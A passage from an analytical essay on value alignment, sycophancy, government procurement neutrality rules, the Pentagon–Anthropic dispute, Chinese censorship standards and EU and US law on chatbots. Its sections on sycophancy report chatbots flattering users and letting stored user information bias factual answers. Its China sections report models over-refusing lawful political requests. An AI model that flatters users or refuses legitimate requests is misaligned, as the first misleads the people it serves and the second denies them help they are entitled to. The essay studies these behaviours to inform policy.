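The match is a rank correlation, and language models judged both columns. Demographic facts barely helped, which suggests that age and party are poor guides to someone's values. Using two well-chosen values worked better than using the full profile. This method needs only a prompt, and it also improved the match for the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best match came with weaker reasoning, though human raters saw a smaller decline (from 4.10 to 3.88) than the model judge did.

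Human raters noticed a much smaller change in values than the correlations suggest. They scored the targeted values at 4.44 out of 6 in ordinary replies and 4.62 in replies from the prompt-only method. The models were worst at reflecting self-enhancement values such as power and achievement, so replies fit an ambitious user's values less well than a caring user's. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test whether users made better decisions. They warn that a value profile is sensitive data and that advice fitted to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so they want companies to get revocable consent and tell users when a reply is tailored.

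### Group portraits

Individual profiles are hard to collect, so many researchers steer models towards groups instead. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 American groups with four small models. On questions where the groups disagreed, the models initially matched a group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this only to 30.2%, while preference training on the group's survey answers raised it to 40.6%.

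This training exaggerated each group's typical views because it rewarded only the most common answer. If 51% of a group supports a policy and 49% opposes it, the model learns that the group supports it. The team also assigned independents to the party they lean towards and left out people who lean towards neither. Democrats started with a better match than Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled after equal amounts of training. The researchers caution that the wider gap is not unfair in itself, since some groups' answers may be harder to learn.

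One remedy is to collect human answers to the questions on which a model is least certain. Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups the model represents poorly, these answers helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. Like Zhao's team, though, they counted the most common answer as correct, so their method doesn't restore the disagreement within a group.

### When following a user becomes flattery

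A user's values are relevant to which holiday or career suits her, but not to whether a vaccine works. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it "memory-induced sycophancy" when stored information about a user, such as her politics, influences an answer that should be neutral and factual. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that giving assistants a memory of the user made their wording more deferential and agreeable, whatever the user's background.

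Users may not object to flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions found it no more appropriate or competent when it was personalised, and regretted their decisions about as much. A company that judges personalisation by user ratings could therefore reward flattery or fail to detect it.

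Training on a group's opinions can also change how a model treats people whose group it does not know. Zhao's team gave its models Reddit posts by people whom commenters had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers validated the posters less than before in all four cases, and those trained on Democrats' answers validated them more in three of the four. The Democratic versions also accepted the poster's account of the conflict less readily, so a single sycophancy score would have hidden part of the change. The researchers point out that a model may have absorbed a group's view of family duties rather than learned to defer to the user. To separate the two, a tester could keep the dispute the same and change only the values the user professes. If the model changes its view of who was at fault, it is probably flattering the user.

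### What companies offer and what they keep fixed

None of these studies reports that a company has put its method into a commercial chatbot. Existing products rely on simpler tools. Businesses can steer a model with a system prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions memory features that let users tailor a chatbot, but notes that most users have little control over how developers build it. Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to be even-handed on contested questions, which is close to Overton pluralism. Research has concentrated on the other two forms. Of the 29 papers Wu and Bodhwani found that stated both a form of pluralism and whose views define success, only four addressed Overton pluralism.

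All these approaches need limits, because a method that can steer a model towards care can also steer it towards cruelty. Sorensen's team supports customisation within an acceptable range and gives hate speech as an example of something a developer might exclude. Other limits are more contestable. Anthropic's rule that Claude should not tell white lies, for example, applies even to users who believe that kindness sometimes justifies them. There are good reasons for the rule, since an assistant that lies to some users is hard for anyone to trust, but it settles a conflict between honesty and kindness the same way for everyone.

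## Government purchasing rules for political and moral neutrality

Most customers have to accept the values a developer has fixed, such as Anthropic's ban on white lies, but the US federal government is a large enough customer to set its own conditions. On 23 July 2025, President Trump made political neutrality one of them by signing Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order applies only to language models that the government buys, and it sets two requirements, called the Unbiased AI Principles. Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, restates both in his instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

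The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Neutrality therefore depends on both the model's answers and the developer's intent, and agencies have since treated the two quite differently.

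### What the OMB memorandum requires

Vought's instructions, memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, cover every language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use or modify it. They exempt national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The contract requirements also do not apply to a contractor's incidental use of a chatbot for its own paperwork, or to models under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check those models before using them.

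Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

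Large developers already publish most of the minimum package for their ordinary customers, so providing it takes little extra work. The package contains little about a model's political leanings unless the developer has chosen to include a bias test in the model card.

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, which OMB says might be the case for public-facing models. The agency can request the system prompts, especially any instructions for questions where information is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can ask which outputs the vendor's filters block. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, and scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages if necessary. From resellers, it can request details of any prompts, filters or fine-tuning they added.

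Under two of the possible requests, a vendor would have to list training that took place abroad and any changes it made to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, that phrase includes California as well as the European Union. OMB does not forbid such changes, but a vendor that made them may have to explain them to a federal agency that might dislike the other government's law.

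How much an agency learns about a model depends on who sells it. Federal agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, who may never have seen the system prompts, and Vought accepts that the developer may not cooperate. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

To enforce the principles, agencies are to make compliance material to eligibility and payment. A vendor can then lose its contract for default if it refuses to correct an identified breach, but not for a single slanted answer, which it gets a chance to fix. New solicitations have had to include these terms since the memorandum came out. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending a contract at the latest. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memorandum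 lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless the director of OMB decides otherwise. OMB mentions no expiry date for the executive order.

### The Energy Department's version

One agency's contract terms are public in full. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to its purchasing officials, dated 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. Before the department invites bids, the office that wants the system has to assess its likely effects, including those on civil rights and privacy, and decide what bias testing it needs. High-impact systems need the written agreement of the department's chief AI officer. The contract then sets up this procedure:

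1. The contractor tests the system for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and gives the department a summary on request.
2. It checks every year, or as often as the department specifies, that the system still complies.
3. If the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice, and the contractor has a set period to carry out a corrective plan at its own expense.
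4. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract.

The clause also changes the meaning of neutrality. The executive order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, whereas the Energy Department's contractors promise that the system will not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, which they could fail to do by accident. This standard is better for readers, because an accidental slant misleads them as much as a deliberate one. But "viewpoint" is extremely broad. A model that gives the age of the Earth as about 4.5 billion years disfavours the viewpoint that it is a few thousand. The truth-seeking half of the clause requires the 4.5-billion-year answer, and the clause has no rule for which duty takes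 priority.

The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and the department gives Microsoft Office as an example of an exempt product. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department has not yet worked out how to apply the policy to research.

### Three versions of the GSA's terms

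The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies, so its standard terms could affect far more purchases than the Energy Department's. The first draft of those terms, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), repeated both principles and kept the executive order's example of an ideological dogma, "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", which OMB's memorandum had left out. It would also have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

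GSA published a second draft in June and asked for comments before deciding what to do next. The new draft dropped the licence and gave contractors the right to written notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It kept the Unbiased AI Principles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, noted that the draft's duties also applied throughout the supply chain, including to developers and operators who might never have signed the contract. The principles were among the main complaints of the technology companies that responded, which included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

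The final terms came out at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that most of the neutrality wording had been removed.

| | March draft | Terms effective from 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful, objective answers | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Neutrality | Nonpartisan tool, no dogmas, no intentional partisan judgments | No general duty |
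| Government's own tests | Bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors | The same list |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order |

The terms no longer list the principles, but contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the terms cover chatbots and AI-enabled office tools and override a supplier's conflicting terms of service. The alert gives 6 November as the planned date for adding them to GSA's standing supply contracts. The terms are a "class deviation", a departure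 from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which there is no date.

The executive order and the OMB memorandum still require contract terms on both principles, but GSA's terms now contain a full duty on only one. So a cautious agency that buys through GSA would probably add its own neutrality clause. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with "Hallelujah", but she also notes that GSA can go only so far while the order stands (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

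### Buying a chatbot for the public

Suppose an agency pays people by the hour to look after their elderly relatives, and wants a chatbot on its website. Most questions will be about forms and payments, but one user asks whether it is wrong to put her father in a care home. Another has noticed that his brother bills for hours he doesn't work, and asks whether to report him. A third wants to refuse a feeding tube for her mother on religious grounds.

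Each of two bidders gives the agency the four standard items: an acceptable use policy that lists banned uses, a model card that reports scores for coding and safety, a guide that explains how to set up the product, and an address for complaints. None of these would show how either model weighs loyalty to a brother against fairness to the programme.

Because the chatbot is for the public, the agency asks for more and gets system prompts and the results of a prompt-pair test. One model treated both sides of political questions equally in 95% of pairs, the other in 89%. (These happen to be the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in 2025.) Whether that difference means anything depends on the number of pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

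$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of pairs each model answered. With 100 pairs it is 3.8 percentage points, and a gap of 6 points is less than twice that, so chance could explain it. With the 1,350 pairs that Anthropic used, it is about 1 point and the gap is real. An agency that asks for a percentage and forgets to ask for $n$ may pick its supplier by luck.

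Suppose the better-scoring model also rates disloyal acts two-thirds of a point more leniently than Americans do, a loyalty gap of the kind that vignette tests find. The political pairs will miss this gap because they only measure whether the model helps Democrats and Republicans equally well. A pair written to test loyalty would probably miss it too. The model could argue equally well for reporting the brother and for speaking to him privately first, and still recommend reporting him whenever a user simply asks what to do. User complaints won't reveal the gap either, because each user sees one reasonable-looking answer. A sanctity gap can go unnoticed in the same way, since a model may be polite while treating the religious objection to the feeding tube as a mere preference.

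The agency could find the gap by testing for it, but deciding what to do with the result is harder. GSA's terms let the government assess any factor it chooses, and the vignettes cost little to run, even with a Spanish version added.

| Rule | Would the loyalty gap be a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14319 | Probably not, unless the developer created it on purpose and it counts as ideological |
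| Energy Department's clause | Arguably, if leniency about disloyalty is a "viewpoint" |
| GSA's terms | No duty covers it, but the government can suspend the model anyway |

I would not want an agency to reject a model over its vignette ratings, and neither should a procurement lawyer, since nobody has shown that those ratings carry over to advice on a website. A more useful test would be to collect fifty questions that carers actually ask, put them to each model in neutral wording, and have people of different faiths and politics mark what the answers left out. The federal rules allow this test but don't require it.

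### No pass mark

None of these documents sets a minimum neutrality score for models. The Energy Department wants its solicitations to include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but for bias it wants only a test and a plan. This approach has some merit, because a fixed pass mark would encourage developers to train for one test, and agencies have different needs. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truthfulness matters more than political balance.

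Without a standard measure, vendors can submit whichever one makes them look least biased. OpenAI could report its very low estimate of bias across all of ChatGPT's replies, while a competitor might cite *The Washington Post*'s much worse result for GPT-5.5. Officials would have to decide which measure to accept, and they could choose a different one for a company they dislike.

This worries civil liberties groups. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she wants the government to test models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could come to mean whatever officials decide to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final terms leave less room for political pressure than the drafts did, though an official could still stretch "objectivity" to coerce a vendor. The fear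 is plausible because the March draft's only example of a dogma came from one side of American politics, and another administration could change the example while keeping the rest of the sentence.

That draft would also have let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Vendors could not have trained on the test questions, but no one outside the government could have checked whether the questions were slanted.

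### Intention is hard to find

The order bans only intentional encoding, which protects developers from blame for what their models learned from the web. But the ban misses most of the problem, because a model can develop a strong political leaning without anyone intending it. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, ordinary collections of example answers changed a model's stance on immigration, although nobody had compiled them for that purpose.

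Strictly applied, the ban might even cover training meant to reduce slant. A developer that trains its model to give both sides on abortion has to decide deliberately which positions are reasonable enough to include, and some people would call that judgment ideological. OMB does not address this. The most practical way to detect deliberate slant is to read the model's instructions, so the right to request system prompts may be the most valuable item on OMB's longer list. A purchaser with access to Grok's real prompt in July 2025 would have seen the lines that xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. However, reading the prompt does not reveal slant that comes from training.

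It is also unclear how far the exception for judgments that users can readily see extends. Anthropic publishes its constitution, and Gab advertises its chatbot Arya as built on Christian and conservative principles, so both could argue that their judgments are readily accessible. An openly partisan model would still have trouble passing as a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, but a value stated in a long document on a company's website might or might not qualify for the exception.

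### Two parties and many values

A rule about parties and ideologies covers only some of the values people disagree about. Neither major American party has a position on whether a daughter should put her father in a care home, so an answer that mentions only her own well-being is nonpartisan. A pluralist would still fault it for leaving out what she owes him, and so might many of the agency's users.

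Requiring a balanced moral profile instead would not help either, since equal weights on the five moral foundations would look partisan to liberals, and unequal weights would look partisan to conservatives. The federal rules avoid this problem by not covering moral profiles at all. That seems wise for a purchasing rule, because an official standard for how much a chatbot should express a value such as sanctity would be worse than no standard.

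The case for restraint is nevertheless stronger for a government chatbot than for a commercial one. Rawls was concerned with how the state may treat citizens who reasonably disagree, and an agency's chatbot represents the state to people who may depend on state payments. That is a reason for it to present the considerations on each side of the care-home question and leave the decision to the family. Some of OMB's optional requests could support this kind of pluralism if an agency chose to use them that way, particularly the requests for customisable instructions, which let an agency adapt a model to its own public, and for tests in several languages.

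### Effects on everyone else's model

Developers sell much the same models to agencies and to the public, so a federal condition could also affect public users in the United States and abroad, depending on how the vendor complies. A special system prompt for federal customers doesn't change the public version, but retraining may, because keeping a separate set of weights for one customer is expensive. The Energy Department's clause mentions both configuration changes and additional training as possible remedies.

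So far there is no sign that the rules have made the public models uniform. A *Post* test six months after the OMB memorandum found large differences between companies, and most of the models still leaned left. The test did not include any special federal versions, and it could not show what the models would have been like without the rules.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's most serious conflict with a supplier in 2026 was about what the military could do with a model. Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). When they could not agree, Trump ordered the federal government to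 stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude for military work.

The Unbiased AI Principles exempt national security systems, so they did not govern these events, and refusing to help with mass surveillance is not a partisan position. The events still bear on a supplier's values, because officials came to treat those values as a defect in the product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected in March to a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution" (Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, disputes the premise. It points out that the limits at issue were in the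 contract, and that Anthropic acknowledged its constitution does not govern military deployments.

The courts have not settled which description matters. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on both the contract dispute and Claude's built-in restrictions, reasoning that together they could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing its own limits. Lin's ruling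 was still in effect at the time.

Michael argued for the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits on military use were undemocratic, because Congress makes the law and no company should "dictate a new set of policies" on top of it (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). This is a sound reason to buy from another company, since an army cannot depend on a tool that may refuse in the middle of an operation. It is a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude. A law that permits a use of AI does not oblige every company to sell for that use, and a supplier that states its limits openly gives the buyer a fair chance to choose another.

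GSA's March draft would have extended the Pentagon's position to civilian purchasing by barring refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies. The benefits agency's chatbot could not have declined a lawful request merely because its maker objected. GSA retreated from the licence by June without a court striking down the wording. The appeals court's ruling may have a longer effect. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Other buyers would then know less about the limits and values of the models they are offered.

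## Laws, disclosure and audits that apply beyond government purchases

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government. Other measures can change the model everybody uses. A state can prescribe the model's values, or regulate certain uses without prescribing values. It can also require developers to disclose what they know, or fund a rival model itself. In the United States, the Constitution limits much of this.

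### China's prescribed values

China goes furthest in prescribing what a chatbot should express. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a model only for its own staff is exempt.

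Providers whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service for serious violations. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. According to a Cyberspace Administration of China notice about recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the process by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered. CEIAS gives totals of 611 and 306 for a year earlier. Each application must display the name and number of the model it uses. This rule would be useful elsewhere too, because it shows when apparently separate products share a model.

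The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) describes how to test a model. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, of which it classes eight as violations of the core socialist values and nine as discrimination.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Sample tested | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
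| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last set must include questions about China's system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by declining to discuss China. The standard also bars developers from pretraining on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

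Despite the name, these tests mostly check for prohibited content, so a model can pass without ever promoting socialism. The pass marks also apply to averages, so a model could fail every question on incitement of separatism and still pass both tests. If a provider builds the smallest permitted question banks, that topic might account for 50 of the 2,000 content questions (2.5%) and 20 of the 500 that the model must refuse (4%). The regulator does not rely on these scores alone. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite an account of specialised teams that audit models' answers to politically sensitive questions. They also describe a 2025 campaign in which companies tightened their filters. Enforcement continued in 2026, when the regulator penalised two apps for labelling violations (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement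 in 2026*).

### How Chinese models behave

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap between the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality is unlikely to explain it. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown a cause.

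Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented place. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

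The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Research on Chinese social media has found a similar priority among human censors, who often tolerate complaints and delete calls to gather. Three of the four models would classify every request when asked, and they correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so confusing it with organising does not explain why they refused so much of it. One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues consider, is that developers play safe because they face worse consequences for permitting too much than for refusing too much. The standard's limit on wrongful refusals should discourage this, but a provider that writes its own question bank can leave such requests out.

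The effects reach beyond China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persist across languages and pass to models trained on its output. A business that downloads such a model should test it even if it has no Chinese customers. Chinese state influence can also enter models through ordinary training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, neither of which is Chinese, gave researchers answers more favorable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese.

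### The European Union's rules by use

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use, with separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the parts most relevant here (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

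| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties already in place |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, education and elections |
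| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules in the first four rows are now in force, but those on high-risk uses are not. According to *EU AI Omnibus*, the high-risk rules cover recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. They also cover marking students' work and systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. In employment, education and elections, providers assess their own compliance, and national authorities can inspect them afterwards. A company that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screen becomes a provider and can't leave these duties to the chatbot's developer, such as OpenAI.

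The required bias check covers health, safety, fundamental rights and discrimination that EU law prohibits. In employment, this includes discrimination based on religion or belief, so the check could catch a model that marks applicants down for church work, but it would probably miss one that gives loyalty little weight. The check may require data on applicants' religion, which companies have been wary of collecting. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

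For elections, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is intended to do. A campaign's persuasion bot would count, but an ordinary chatbot that recommends a party when a voter asks, as in the Dutch test, probably would not, because its developer did not build it to influence votes.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must explain the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a statement of values, but developers must provide the documentation only to the EU's AI Office on request, not to the public. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice includes harmful manipulation among these risks, which might cover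 a model optimised for persuasion but would hardly cover one that tends to list only one side's arguments.

The AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be politically neutral or to weigh moral values in any particular way. I think that is the right choice for a law covering 27 countries with different politics, but it means that full application in 2028 won't settle how models should handle political and moral disagreement.

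Providers also lack detailed guidance on how to comply. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The European Commission has not asked for standards for general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly gave providers more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A developer of hiring software might agree that the demands are excessive and still welcome the extra time.

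### What American governments may not do

The US First Amendment stops governments from dictating most private speech, including companies' speech. The most relevant case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws on how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. A law that required every chatbot to treat both parties equally would have that aim. Congress could therefore hardly extend the Unbiased AI Principles to the whole market, but the government has more freedom over what it buys.

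The courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold in May 2025, at that early stage, that it does. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a decision that people leave to an AI tool still expresses a human view. On that reasoning, a developer that writes down its values and trains a model to follow them has a stronger claim to protection than one whose model picked up its leanings from the web. Deliberately chosen values would then be the hardest for a state to regulate, although the federal purchasing rules single them out. Users also have a right to receive information, which may protect a chatbot's answers even if they express nobody's views.

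Officials can pressure companies without passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey relied on consumer protection law, arguing that a company misleads customers if it presents a slanted product as neutral. This theory has some merit, because a state can reasonably hold a company to its advertising if it claims a specific, measurable kind of neutrality. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of enforcement to suppress views they dislike.

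State laws that don't regulate viewpoints are legally safer, but they also do less about values. According to Mills, California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, but it imposes no duty regarding moral or political slant.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those that make models alter "truthful outputs". Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration also needs Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year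 preemption of state laws* (2026)). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

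### Publishing instructions and specifications

Even if a government may not choose a model's values, it may want the public to know them. Several developers already publish specifications, and some publish system prompts. Outsiders can check a specification by testing the model against it, as Zhang's team did with OpenAI's. A published prompt is harder to check because users can't see which prompt the company is running, as the Grok incident of July 2025 showed.

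A dated log of every change to the prompt would help if an outside auditor could compare it with the live system. Companies may reasonably keep some lines secret, such as those that help block abuse, and show them only to the auditor. Even a complete and accurate prompt leaves out what the model learned in training, so users also need to know how it behaves.

American law makes it difficult to require such disclosures. Courts allow a state to demand purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A requirement to report a model's "ideological bias" could fail for the same reason, since applying that label means taking a position. A requirement to publish the model's answers to a fixed set of questions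 would have a better chance, as would a voluntary standard that large customers ask for.

### A minimum value profile

The table below sketches what such a standard could contain. I drafted it myself, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. Following it would add about two pages to a model card.

| Entry | What the developer reports | Mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up | Exact version, date, language, system prompt and reasoning setting | Testing a model that nobody uses |
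| Moral ratings | Each foundation separately, compared with people in at least three countries, with the range over several forms of the question | Treating one country as the norm, or wording as a value |
| Value conflicts | What the model did in realistic tasks, including how often it compromised, asked or declined | Creating a ranking by forcing a choice |
| Politics | Share of one-sided answers to neutral questions, results for paired requests, and the number of questions | Reporting only the more flattering test |
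| Refusals | Refusals and evasive answers to the same request set in different countries and languages | Missing restrictions that look like polite help |
| Instructions | The same tests with a typical business's system prompt | Assuming that the default carries over |
| Changes | Differences from the previous version | Silent updates |

An entry for loyalty might read "−0.6 compared with Americans (−0.8 to −0.3 over six forms of the question), −0.1 compared with Norwegians" (the numbers are invented). The comparison needs several countries because a reader in Oslo would see nothing unusual in this model, while a reader in Dallas would know to look out for answers that give loyalty less weight than Americans typically do.

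Running the vignettes in six forms and five languages would take about 35,000 short requests per model, and developers could share the cost of the human samples.

I left out an overall score because calculating one would require deciding how much loyalty is correct. The moral ratings are the least useful entry for most buyers, since nobody has shown that they predict the advice a model gives. A school or a bank would learn more from the entries on conflicts and politics.

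### Independent tests

Developers choose their own test conditions and can train on the questions, so someone else should repeat the tests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) shows that outsiders can do part of this without special access. It tracked, every week or two, how often OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refused material from Wikipedia articles on social issues. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. A business that switched between them would have changed how often its product refused such material, perhaps without knowing it.

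When a behaviour is this rare, a small audit can miss it. If a model does something in a share $r$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent requests never show it is

$$(1-r)^n$$

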